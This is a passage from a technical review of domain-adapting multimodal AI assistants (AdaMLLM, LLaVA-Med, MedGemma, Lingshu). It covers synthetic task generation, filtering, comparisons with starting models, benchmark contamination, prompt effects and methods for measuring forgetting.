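Cheng and colleagues developed the fourth method furthest. They trained one open assistant, LLaVA-v1.6 with 8 billion parameters, to write tasks for medicine, food and remote sensing. They used these tasks to adapt three models, and called the adapted models AdaMLLM.

They first combined two existing datasets into seed data to teach the writer. Vision-FLAN covers 191 tasks, such as identifying an animal or counting chairs, with 1,000 examples of each. ALLaVA adds a caption and a longer answer to the same images. Each seed example has an image, a caption, an instruction, a short answer and a long answer. The examples cover 20 image domains.

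The researchers say they use only open models to make their data. This is true for the specialist images, which never have to leave the developers' computers. But ALLaVA's developers used GPT-4V to make their additions, so the model that writes the data was trained partly on a closed model's output.

In training, the writer model received an image and its caption, and the loss covered only the instruction and the two answers, so the model learned to write a question for any captioned image and answer it twice. But an early version largely ignored the captions and produced simple questions with little variety. People had written the Vision-FLAN instructions from the images alone, so the captions did little to help predict them.

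The remedy was to replace 10% of the seed images with blank ones, so that the writer had to rely on the caption in those examples. Human grades rose from 66.3 to 71.3 for accuracy and from 81.0 to 85.5 for diversity. The blank images also raised the adapted assistant's scores from 55.8 to 58.3 in medicine and from 35.9 to 42.0 in food.

The team then ran the writer on about 470,000 raw image-caption pairs from PubMed Central, 510,000 pairs whose captions GPT-4V had refined for PubMedVision, 130,000 recipes with photographs and 40,000 captioned remote sensing images.

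Many of the resulting answers were wrong, and checking them would have required experts. Cheng and colleagues instead had Llama 3, a text-only model, check whether the short answer agreed with the long one. If the long answer described four chairs and the short one was "two", the filter discarded the task. It also removed open-ended questions, such as requests for background information, because it is hard to judge whether their answers agree. Cheng and colleagues kept about 30% of the tasks, using the long answer as the reasoning and the short one as the conclusion.

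Each training conversation also includes a request to describe the image, with the original caption as the answer. If no task remains for an image, this is the only request. For the raw medical data, 150,000 tasks remained for 470,000 images, so about two thirds of the conversations contain only the captioning request and its answer.

### Errors that the filter misses

Filtering raised the average accuracy grade of the medical answers from 64.3 for short answers and 61.0 for long ones to 75.1 for the combined answers it kept. These grades are averages on a five-point scale, converted to a 100-point scale, not percentages of correct answers. An answer with the right conclusion but wrong reasoning still gets four points out of five.

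Agreement between the two answers is weak evidence that they are correct, because the same model generated both. The seed format puts the short answer first, so the model can make the long answer fit a mistake in the short one. And because Llama 3 receives no image, it cannot detect when both answers describe something the image doesn't show.

The problem appears in two of the examples that Cheng and colleagues print to show the strengths of their tasks. One is a CT scan of the eye sockets, with a caption that describes a sunken right eye, a bone defect, missing fat and scarring. The writer asked where "the lesion" was, and answered that it was in the right eye socket and looked denser than "the surrounding brain tissue". The location agrees with the caption, but the caption mentions no dense lesion, and the eye socket is not inside the brain.

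The other example has three X-rays of a bone that surgeons are lengthening, with a label for each phase of the treatment. The writer asked what the gap between the bone ends is called and gave "Distraction" as the correct choice, but that is the name of the phase in the middle panel. The example passes the filter because its reasoning and conclusion agree.

The filter also tends to keep questions with short, definite answers, and probably easy ones, because two answers to such questions are more likely to match. A model trained on the remaining tasks gets little practice with open questions, apart from describing images.

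Huang and colleagues used a stricter check for MedSynVQA. A second model received the image, the caption and the citing text, and checked each question against a list of requirements, including a single correct option and agreement between image and text. Of 23,788 figures with captions, 13,087 yielded an accepted question. The check improved the adapted models' average scores by only 1.1 and 0.2 points. *Beyond Captions* reports that in early experiments with such checks, a vision model's errors led it to reject valid samples, especially dense figures with several panels.

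### Results in medicine, food and remote sensing

Cheng and colleagues tested the adapted models without further training on each test. The average scores before and after adaptation, with the raw captions as the medical source, were:

| Starting model | Medicine | Food | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6, 8 billion weights | 44.7 → 58.3 | 33.8 → 42.0 | 53.8 → 70.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion weights | 41.2 → 54.3 | 37.1 → 40.3 | 47.9 → 58.8 |
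| Llama 3.2, 11 billion weights | 53.9 → 60.7 | 48.0 → 47.8 | 52.9 → 69.1 |

These averages combine accuracy with measures of word overlap, so they are only a rough guide. Llama 3.2 did not improve overall in food, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. Its score for identifying the foods in a picture fell from 47.6 to 42.0, which cancelled its gains on other food tests. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL also lost about two points each on PMC-VQA, a medical multiple-choice test.

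Much of the gain in remote sensing comes from a single captioning test, NWPU, on which LLaVA-v1.6 rose from 26.1 to 72.1. The training data included NWPU captions from outside the test set, so the model could learn how that collection's captions are worded. Without this test, the gains shrink to 7.3 points for LLaVA-v1.6, 4.5 for Qwen2-VL and 5.9 for Llama 3.2.

AdaMLLM also beat models that the team had trained on other developers' instructions. Training on LLaVA-Med's data lowered LLaVA-v1.6's medical average from 44.7 to 42.5, while training on PubMedVision instead raised it to 50.5. LLaVA-Chef's rule-based tasks lowered the food average of all three models.

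More accurate data did not lead to better results here. Graders scored the tasks GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA-Med higher than AdaMLLM's for accuracy (84.4 against 75.1) but lower for complexity (41.7 against 83.2). More complex tasks may teach more. AdaMLLM's tasks also end in a short, definite answer, which most of the tests require. The seed data for AdaMLLM's task writer also included training questions from VQA-RAD, one of the test sets.

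### One training stage or two

Cheng and colleagues also departed from LLaVA-Med's two stages. They argue that a specialist field offers few kinds of tasks to begin with, and that splitting them over two stages leaves even less variety in each. They therefore trained on captions and tasks together. With their own tasks, the two procedures compare as follows:

| Starting model | Raw PubMed Central captions: two stages / one | Refined captions: two stages / one | Recipes: two stages / one |
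|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 55.6 / 58.3 | 58.6 / 60.3 | 29.0 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5 / 54.3 | 59.5 / 55.7 | 38.2 / 40.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 59.2 / 60.7 | 60.3 / 62.0 | 40.9 / 47.8 |

Training in a single stage wins seven of the nine comparisons, losing only the two medical ones with Qwen2-VL. When the team repeated the comparisons with the older instructions, which came from the rules, GPT-4 and GPT-4V, a single stage won only five, and none with Llama 3.2. Across all 18 comparisons, it won all six with LLaVA-v1.6 and three of six with each of the other models.

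This could be because the first stage of LLaVA-v1.6's two-stage runs trained only the projector, whereas the other two models trained all their weights in both stages. The comparisons with LLaVA-v1.6 therefore change both the number of stages and which weights learn from the captions. In the 12 comparisons that change only the number of stages, neither procedure has an advantage.

Another run suggests that the separate caption stage was itself harmful. The researchers trained LLaVA-v1.6 on captions first, as usual, and then on captions and tasks together, in the same mix as single-stage training. The medical score was 54.9, compared with 58.3 for single-stage training. A lack of variety in the second stage cannot explain the difference, since the mix was the same. The first stage used the high learning rate that LLaVA's developers had chosen for a new projector, and this may have overwritten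 the good projector that LLaVA-v1.6 already had.

The recipe results show a different kind of damage. LLaVA-v1.6 scored 25.3 for writing a recipe from a photograph after the caption stage. After the second stage, which contained other food tasks but no recipes, its score fell to 16.2, below the 18.6 it had before adaptation. Training on all the data in a single stage gave 24.8. For recipes, the case for a single stage is strong because the second stage erased the gain from the first.

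### What captions and tasks each contribute

Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaVA-v1.6 on parts of the data:

| Training data | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| Captions only | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Written tasks only | 54.2 | 36.8 |
| General tasks in the same format | 49.8 | 36.0 |
| General tasks and the field's captions | 55.3 | 38.6 |
| Written tasks and captions | 58.3 | 42.0 |

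Training on captions alone lowered the model's medical score by 18 points, much as the caption stage had made LLaVA-Med worse. But the same captions added 4.1 points when the model trained on them together with the written tasks. The captions are evidently useful, and the harm comes from training on them alone. When some conversations also contain a question, the model has to use the request to choose the right kind of answer, and it can learn from the captions without losing that ability.

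The variety can come from outside the specialist field. The general tasks, which are the seed data put into the same format and through the same filter, gave 5.1 of the 13.6 points gained in medicine. Adding medical captions raised the gain to 10.6 points, and questions written specifically for the medical images added the last 3.0. The seed data includes VQA-RAD questions, which may have inflated the general tasks' share, but a developer with little money could still get much of the benefit from captions and an existing general dataset.

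Varied questions are not enough either. When the team skipped the filter and trained only on the short answers, the medical score was 31.2, well below the starting model's. When they trained only on the long answers, again without the filter, it was 44.4. Both runs also changed the form of the answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement to 58.3 came from the filter.

All 12 test sets in the paper and its appendix come from the three target fields. Cheng and colleagues do not test AdaMLLM on everyday photographs, general knowledge, instruction following or safety, so their results do not show whether it got worse in these areas as it improved in the target fields.

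*Beyond Captions* tested general abilities as well as medical ones, using questions on charts, scientific figures and many college subjects. It trained Qwen3.5, a model with 4 billion weights, on 13.65 billion tokens of BIOMEDICA's images and captions, then on 50,000 general instructions. Training on the instructions alone gave averages of 62.4 on the medical tests and 63.3 on the general ones. Adding the image and caption training left the medical average at 62.4 but lowered the general one to 60.9. When the training data also included the article passages that refer to each figure, the averages were 63.9 and 63.3, with 30% fewer tokens. In a smaller experiment, replacing those passages with random text from the same article lowered the medical average by 1.75 points and the general one by 3.40.

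## Whether an adapted model beats its starting model in the domain

The domain gain is the adapted model's score on a test from its field minus the starting model's score on the same test, under equal conditions. On a test of N questions, let b be the number that the adapted model alone answers correctly, and c the number that the starting model alone answers correctly. Then:

domain gain = (b − c) / N

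Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. A comparison under equal conditions uses the same questions, images and scoring for both models, and puts equal effort into finding a good prompt for each. If the testers fine-tune the models on the test's own training questions, both must get the same amount of training. LLaVA-Med's main published comparison with LLaVA did not meet this last condition.

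Developers often report that their adapted model beats earlier published results, or general models of a certain size, rather than its starting model. Such comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of adaptation, because the models also differ in age, design and general training. Their results can also conflict. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) found general assistants ahead of medical ones of the same size on every type of image, while *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* (2025) found that medical assistants often match or surpass larger general ones. Neither finding measures an adapted model's gain over its starting model. The hallucination test, for example, compared MedGemma, Google's medical assistant, with Qwen3-VL, but MedGemma started from Gemma 3.

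### Twelve medical models against their starting models

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten medical language models and two medical multimodal assistants outperformed their starting models on medical tasks. For the assistants, they compared LLaVA-Med with the first version of LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo with Open-Flamingo. Med-Flamingo's developers had adapted Open-Flamingo, a general assistant, using medical textbooks and PubMed figures.

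The team chose the prompt for each model separately. They tried 11 question layouts with each of 10 sets of three worked examples, and kept the combination that scored best on separate validation questions. In tests without examples, they chose only the layout. To measure uncertainty, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the medical model's gain each time. They counted the medical model as better if the middle 95% of these gains lay entirely above zero, worse if it lay entirely below, and tied otherwise.

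| Test | Comparisons | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants, image questions, no examples | 16 | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Assistants, image questions, three examples | 16 | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |
| Language models, medical knowledge, no examples | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Language models, medical knowledge, three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Language models, clinical notes, no examples | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
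| Language models, clinical notes, three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

For the assistants, the 6.3% win rate is one win in 16 comparisons, by LLaVA-Med. The models may still have differed in some of the many ties, because five of the eight image tests have only 25 questions each. These five are subjects from MMMU, a set of college exam questions. If the medical model got 7 questions right that the starting model missed, and missed 2 that the starting model got right, the gain would be 20 points, but the 95% interval would run from about −2 to 42 and the result would count as a tie. Scores within each pair were mostly similar on the three larger tests, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, which have 272 to 3,391 closed questions.

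Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both assistants and their starting models on the training questions of these three sets, searching for good training settings for each model. LLaVA-Med then tied with LLaVA on two sets and lost on the third. Med-Flamingo tied with its starting model on two sets and beat it by 3.5 points on PathVQA. In LLaVA-Med's own paper, LLaVA-Med led LLaVA by 26 points on the closed PathVQA questions after equal fine-tuning. That lead disappeared in the new comparison, which supports the suspicion that LLaVA's original run was poor. However, Jeong and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices in LLaVA and LLaVA-Med, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give a different result.

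The medical language models did worst on clinical notes with three examples. This result rests on ten models and three datasets, and it partly reflects the format of the answers. When the team restricted the models to the letters of the answer choices, the share of losses fell from 56.7% to 43.3%. Answer format could also make a medical model look better than it was. Clinical-Camel won 87.5% of its clinical-note tests without examples, but its starting model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, had no instruction tuning and did not reliably give usable answers. When both models were given three examples showing the answer format, Clinical-Camel won none of the tests.

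The medical language models showed the clearest benefit after fine-tuning on the test's own training questions. On medical knowledge, they then won 53.8% of comparisons with their starting models and lost none, although the average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties. Jeong and colleagues suggest that training on PubMed, the main source for most of the medical training data, added little to the starting models because common general training collections already include it.

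An earlier version, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), covered seven language models and no clinical notes, so its percentages differ slightly. Both versions are now mainly of historical interest for multimodal assistants, because LLaVA and Open-Flamingo date from 2023 and developers now use different starting models and medical data.

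### Newer pairs

In more recent comparisons, adapted models score between zero and about ten points higher than their starting models. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,534 questions with images from Korean medical licensing exams, each describing a patient and offering five answers. The results include five medical assistants whose starting models were also tested. Lingshu, which appears twice, is a medical adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

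| Adapted model | Starting model's score | Adapted model's score | Domain gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu, 7 billion weights | 46.6 | 46.6 | 0.0 |
| Lingshu, 32 billion | 63.0 | 66.1 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma, 4 billion | 34.3 | 34.4 | +0.1 |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4 billion | 34.3 | 44.4 | +10.1 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | 57.3 | 56.8 | −0.5 |

Choi and colleagues used one prompt for all models and reported no margins of error. If two models differ on about 30% of the questions, the 95% margin is roughly 2.7 points either way, so the larger Lingshu's gain is only just distinguishable from chance. MedGemma 1.5's gain is well beyond that margin. The two small MedGemma models share a starting model, so the ten-point difference between them must come from how Google adapted them.

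An adapted model that beats its starting model in the domain may still not be the best choice. The version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering, a newer general model with 32 billion weights, scored 83.7 on the same exam, 17.6 points more than Lingshu. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.9.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with two medical adaptations of it. They asked all three models 6,048 yes/no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, and the correct answer was "yes" for exactly half. The starting model scored 51.8%, HuatuoGPT-Vision 53.4% and Lingshu 62.0%.

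These averages don't show a large difference on pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air between it and the chest wall. Of 432 X-rays that showed one, Lingshu identified 67%, while HuatuoGPT-Vision and the starting model identified none. On a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, Lingshu found 86%, with false alarms on 25% of the X-rays without one, and the other two again found none. Kale and Bajwa don't examine whether Lingshu's developers had trained it on any of these images, so the size of its gain is somewhat uncertain.

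### Multiple choice against open questions

Gong, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Med-CMR*, found that whether an adapted model beats its starting model can depend on the form of the question. They built a test of 16,655 multiple-choice questions, with five options each, and 3,998 open ones, using images from published case reports and research articles. GPT-5 mini wrote the questions and took the correct answers from the captions, and physicians reviewed them. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, graded the open answers. Agreement with the correct answer and visual accuracy (how well the answer described the image) each made up 40% of the open score.

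| Adapted model and its starting model | Multiple choice: start → adapted | Open questions: start → adapted | Visual accuracy on open questions: start → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, Gemma 3 | 26.0 → 14.9 | 28.1 → 32.1 | 18.5 → 26.7 |
| Lingshu 7B, Qwen2.5-VL | 31.1 → 27.3 | 34.0 → 40.9 | 26.2 → 33.5 |
| MedGemma 27B, Gemma 3 | 37.1 → 28.9 | 35.4 → 31.5 | 26.0 → 20.6 |
| Lingshu 32B, Qwen2.5-VL | 33.4 → 30.5 | 41.2 → 43.0 | 33.6 → 35.8 |

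All four medical models scored 2.9 to 11.1 points lower than their starting models on multiple-choice questions, but three of the four scored higher on open questions.

The test slightly exaggerates the multiple-choice losses because the team had removed every question that Lingshu 7B, its starting model and LLaVA-Med all answered correctly. This removed the same number of correct answers from Lingshu 7B and its starting model, so it can widen the gap between them in percentage points but can't create it.

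To explain the losses, Gong and colleagues reviewed 300 multiple-choice questions that a larger starting model had answered correctly and its medical version had missed. They describe two kinds of error. Some medical models reasoned toward the right diagnosis but overlooked a subtle visual detail. Others matched a few prominent features to a textbook diagnosis and ignored the rest of the case. Gong and colleagues conclude that medical tuning had weakened general multimodal reasoning.

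The evidence for this explanation is weak. The sample contains only questions that the medical models lost. Questions that the starting models lost were not reviewed in the same way, and they might show the same two kinds of error. Results on the open questions also count against the explanation. Visual accuracy rose in three of the four pairs, but it should have fallen if tuning had generally made the models worse at noticing details.

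MedGemma 4B's score of 14.9% also suggests that something besides weaker reasoning was involved, since weaker reasoning should lower a score only toward the 20% expected from random guessing. The scoring software had to extract an answer from each reply, so the model may often have replied in a form that the software could not use. The wrong options may also have been especially tempting, because the team had selected them to be difficult.

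An experiment by Gong and colleagues helps to distinguish a real decline in ability from an effect of the question format. They took 500 multiple-choice questions on which the general models had done better and asked them again as open questions. Although this selection favoured the starting models, Lingshu 32B scored higher than its starting model on the open versions, so much of its loss seems to come from the multiple-choice format. MedGemma 27B scored lower than its starting model, Gemma 3, in both formats, which is consistent with a real decline.

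The open scores also have a weakness, because their grader, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reads only text and must judge visual accuracy without the image. Gong and colleagues observed that medical models often wrote plausible diagnostic descriptions even when they missed fine details, and such answers could earn undeserved credit. In a check on 200 questions, the grader's rankings agreed well with those of two people, but the check covered only one medical model, MedGemma 27B.

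### How domain tests can mislead

If only the adapted model has trained on test material, this inflates its measured gain over its starting model in the domain. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced patient identifiers through collections of digitized pathology slides. They found that the training data of WSI-LLaVA, a pathology assistant, included 92.3% of the patients in SlideBench, a test that researchers had treated as new to it. The assistant scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on patients from its training data than on others.

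The overlap is certain, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the four groups of unseen cases each held only 14 to 58 questions, and one group contained another. Removing shared patients may not solve the problem. In another pathology set, WSI-VQA, the training and test parts have no patients in common, but every test patient comes from a hospital that also supplied training slides, so a model can learn a laboratory's staining and scanning style instead of the disease.

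Similar images are not always a sign of contamination. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, searched 1.85 million PubMed Central figures for close matches to test images. They found matches for 4.2% or 19.8% of the SLAKE images, depending on the encoder. They inspected the 20 closest matches and found the same type of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one doubtful case. VQA-RAD was the cleanest of the three sets, though this result concerns general training data, not the images that VQA-RAD's own training and test parts share. Developers also sometimes train on test material openly. *MedGPT-oss* (2026) notes that Lingshu's training included the development questions from the medical part of MMMU.

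A model can also raise its benchmark score without learning anything about images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion weights on the questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray set, with all images removed. On the held-out test questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It could only have used clues in the wording of the questions and answers. A developer who trained a multimodal assistant on the same questions might see a large domain gain that did not come from reading X-rays.

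To check whether an adapted model's gain comes from better vision, evaluators can measure the gain again without images. They should credit the adaptation with better vision only if the gain shrinks. Swapping images is a stricter test. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was correct. Even four systems that did use the image repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the swap.

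The wording of the prompt can decide whether there is any gain at all. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, showed 100 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumonia, to MedGemma and its starting model, both with 4 billion weights. These are the percentages of correct answers for three ways of asking:

| Question | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Domain gain |
|---|---|---|---|
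| A) Pneumonia, B) No pneumonia | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| A) No pneumonia, B) Pneumonia | 52 | 75 | 23 |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 15 | 72 | 57 |

Reversing the two options raises the gain from zero to 23 points. The 57-point gain in the last row arises mostly because Gemma 3 gave no definite answer for 84 of the 100 images, so it reflects how often the models answer more than how well they diagnose. Jeong and colleagues show that such effects can distort a whole study. When they chose each prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to its starting model and ignored statistical uncertainty, the medical assistants' win rate with no examples in the prompt rose from 6.3% to 62.5%.

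When open questions are scored by counting the words an answer shares with the reference, a wrong answer can score well and a correct one can score zero. If the reference is "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", the answer "The heart and lungs look normal" is correct but contains none of its words. A model that has learned how a dataset words its answers therefore gains points even if it understands the images no better. The 46-point rise of one AdaMLLM model on the NWPU remote sensing captions is probably an example.

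Exact matching also lowers a model's score when its answers take an unusual form. BioMedGPT-LM, one of the ten medical language models, lost every clinical-note comparison when it was given no examples and could write freely, often because it refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When Jeong and colleagues restricted it to the answer letters, it won half of those comparisons.

### Whether adaptation helps with unfamiliar images

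Defenders of adaptation can reply that these disappointing averages combine results on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. A general model may already have been trained on the medical text, as Jeong and colleagues suggest, and its web training data will include many chest X-rays but far fewer images of, say, stained blood cells under a microscope. If so, adaptation should help more with the less familiar images.

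The Korean exam allows a rough test, because Choi and colleagues report scores by type of image. The domain gains of the five medical assistants were:

| Adapted model | X-rays (586 images) | Blood smears (49) | MRI scans (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu 7B | −2.1 | +11.7 | +9.9 |
| Lingshu 32B | +3.2 | +10.1 | +11.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | −1.4 | +2.3 | −18.5 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | +11.6 | +27.1 | 0.0 |
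| MedGemma 27B | +0.3 | +7.0 | −5.0 |

The gain is larger for blood smears than for X-rays in all five pairs, as the reply predicts. But a ten-point difference on 49 images is about five questions at most, and every pair answered the same questions, so a few unusual ones could produce the whole pattern. The MRI results show no consistent direction. The questions also describe the patient, so a model can improve on them through better medical knowledge alone.

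McLaughlin and colleagues found that MedGemma did better than its starting model at detecting brain tumours on MRI scans, where they are often easy to see, but not at recognizing breast cancer in stained tissue, although its medical training included such tissue. They measured performance with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On their balanced test sets, a model that always answers "yes" would score 67, so a lower score can result from answering "yes" less often as well as from poor image recognition.

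The best evidence that adaptation can improve a model's reading of images comes from Kale and Bajwa's pneumothorax test. They measured how strongly each model favored "yes" before it answered, and calculated how often this value was higher for a random X-ray with a pneumothorax than for a random one without. This measure doesn't depend on how readily a model answers "yes", and guessing gives 50%. The starting model reached 58.6%, HuatuoGPT-Vision 64.1% and Lingshu 84.1%. Lingshu was much better than the starting model at distinguishing the two kinds of X-ray, and it also reported a pneumothorax more readily.

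Chest X-rays are among the most common medical images, so the starting model's weakness here was in recognising a particular finding rather than in handling an unfamiliar type of image. HuatuoGPT-Vision started with the same weakness, and medical training barely changed it. A weakness in the starting model therefore leaves room for a domain gain, but achieving that gain depends on the training. Kale and Bajwa did not determine which difference between the two training programmes was responsible for the different results.

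## What counts as forgetting and how it is measured

Forgetting is the counterpart of the domain gain. Testers choose held-out benchmarks, which test abilities that the domain training did not aim at, and subtract the adapted model's score from the starting model's. For m benchmarks, with sⱼ as the starting model's score on benchmark j and aⱼ as the adapted model's:

forgetting = (1/m) Σⱼ (sⱼ − aⱼ)

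On one benchmark of N questions, the fall is the domain-gain formula with its sign reversed. With L for the questions that only the starting model gets right (losses) and G for those that only the adapted model gets right (gains), it is:

sⱼ − aⱼ = (L − G) / N

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for reporting losses and gains separately, because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. If the two are combined, a model that loses 30 correct answers and gains 30 others has a forgetting score of zero, even though it now answers different questions correctly.

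### Choices behind the number

The amount of forgetting measured depends on which model is used as the baseline. In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started from a Llama 2 model that they had already tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction set. Tuning it further on another instruction set lowered its average over four groups of text tests from 51.9 to 45.2. This drop excludes any change caused by the Alpaca training.

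The unit matters too, because papers report forgetting both in points and as a percentage of the starting score. In the same experiment, the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 40.5 to 31.1, which is 9.4 points or 23%.

Whether a study finds forgetting can depend on which abilities it tests. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on legal data. Compared with the starting model, its scores rose slightly on two popular benchmarks, by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 0.7% on IFEval (a test of instruction following), but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

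Prompts also affect the measurement. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialized in programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

### Four reasons for a lower score

Suppose a question shows a cat and asks for the letter of the correct option, which is C. An adapted model can lose the point in four ways:

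- **Lost knowledge:** it no longer recognizes the cat and answers B.
- **Wrong form:** it answers "cat", and the scoring software accepts only a letter.
- **Ignoring the question:** it answers "no fracture", as its medical training taught it to.
- **Chance:** the starting model guessed C, and the adapted model guesses something else.

Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, distinguish essential forgetting, the loss of knowledge, from superficial forgetting, a change in the form of the answer. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on eight image tasks, one after another, updating all the weights of its language model. The final model scored 2.95% on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they rewrote 20% of each task's examples in four other answer styles and repeated the training, the final ScienceQA score was 74.5%.

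Most of the collapse on ScienceQA therefore came from training on one answer style at a time. Some of that collapse may still have been a real loss of knowledge, because Chen and colleagues note that varied answers may also slightly reduce such loss. On another task, which asks for an object's coordinates, the score was zero with either version of the data.

### A worked example

Take an invented test of 200 general questions with four options each. The starting model answers 140 correctly. After medical adaptation, 30 of those answers become wrong and 10 wrong answers become right, so the adapted model gets 120. The fall is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 points. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having only 200 questions, is:

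√(L + G − (L − G)²/N) / N = √(40 − 2) / 200 = 0.031

The standard error is 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval for the fall of about 4 to 16 points. A different choice of questions would therefore probably still show a fall. With only 50 questions and the same proportions, the interval would include zero.

The standard error does not cover variation between training runs. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.3 points across three random seeds on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its method changed those scores by less than 0.2 points, too little to count as a loss.

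Guessing inflates both the losses and the gains. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. If its guesses before and after training are independent, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck is:

(1 − s)(1 − a) / (k − 1) = 0.3 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.04

The same formula gives the share that go from wrong to right. In the example, luck would account for 8 of the 30 losses and 8 of the 10 gains. Subtracting 8 from both leaves the 10-point fall unchanged, but it suggests that the adapted model learned almost nothing new here. The estimate of 8 is probably too high, since an adapted model is likely to repeat many of its starting model's guesses.

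Now suppose that the scoring software accepted only letters, and a person reads the replies again. In 14 of the 30 losses, the adapted model named the correct option in words. The person must apply the same rule to the starting model, and finds that it had done this in 2 of the 10 apparent gains. If the other 160 results stay the same, the two scoring rules compare as follows:

| Scoring rule | Losses | Gains | Fall | Standard error |
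|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 30 | 10 | 10.0 points | 3.1 |
| Correct option in any form | 16 | 8 | 4.0 points | 2.4 |

Six of the ten points disappear, and the remaining four could be due to chance. The strict score is still useful because it measures whether the replies are usable, and a hospital's software may need the letter. The lenient score is closer to measuring what the model knows.

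### EMT: assistants tested as image classifiers

*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality), the first test designed to measure forgetting in multimodal assistants. EMT prompts an assistant to answer with only one label from a list for each image. GPT-3.5 then checks whether the reply matches the correct label. The images come from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 10 and 100 classes) and miniImageNet (pictures in 100 classes).

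Zhai and colleagues first compared four kinds of assistant with their own vision encoders. LLaVA with 7 billion weights scored 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on miniImageNet, while its encoder, CLIP, scored 95.4% and 78.9%. They call this gap catastrophic forgetting, but LLaVA's encoder was frozen throughout, so it can't have forgotten anything. CLIP also classifies by picking the best match from a list of labels, whereas LLaVA has to write its answer. The gap shows how much of the encoder's information fails to reach the written answer. It does not measure loss through domain adaptation, because no earlier version of LLaVA had the higher score.

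Their other experiment does compare a model with its earlier self. They tuned LLaVA on one image set at a time, with answers such as "The object is a(n) airplane", and tested it on all four. These are the scores when they trained only the projector, on CIFAR-100:

| Passes through CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | miniImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 34.5 | 56.7 | 14.1 | 57.0 |
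| 1 | 72.9 | 64.5 | 33.9 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 52.3 | 30.9 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 83.9 | 31.5 | 22.6 | 17.9 |

One pass improved the scores on the other two picture sets, and more passes reduced them, though the miniImageNet score stayed above its starting level. The score on digits fell immediately. When the team also trained the language model with LoRA, the CIFAR-10 score fell to 3.3% after one pass, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

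The replies show why. A model tuned on digits answered "The airplane is 8." After tuning on CIFAR-10, a model called 95% of the French bulldogs in miniImageNet "dog", and called the aircraft carriers either "ship" (75%) or "airplane" (25%). Its answers used labels from its training instead of those listed in the question. But they still depended on the image, so the model could still tell a dog from a ship.

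Zhai and colleagues also scored the replies in another way. They used CLIP's text encoder to find the permitted label closest to each reply, so "The airplane is 8" counts as "airplane". The choice of scoring rule can turn a loss into a gain, or a gain into a loss:

| Tuned on, parts trained | Tested on | GPT-3.5 judge: before → after | Closest label: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, projector | CIFAR-10 | 56.7 → 9.3 | 68.1 → 80.9 |
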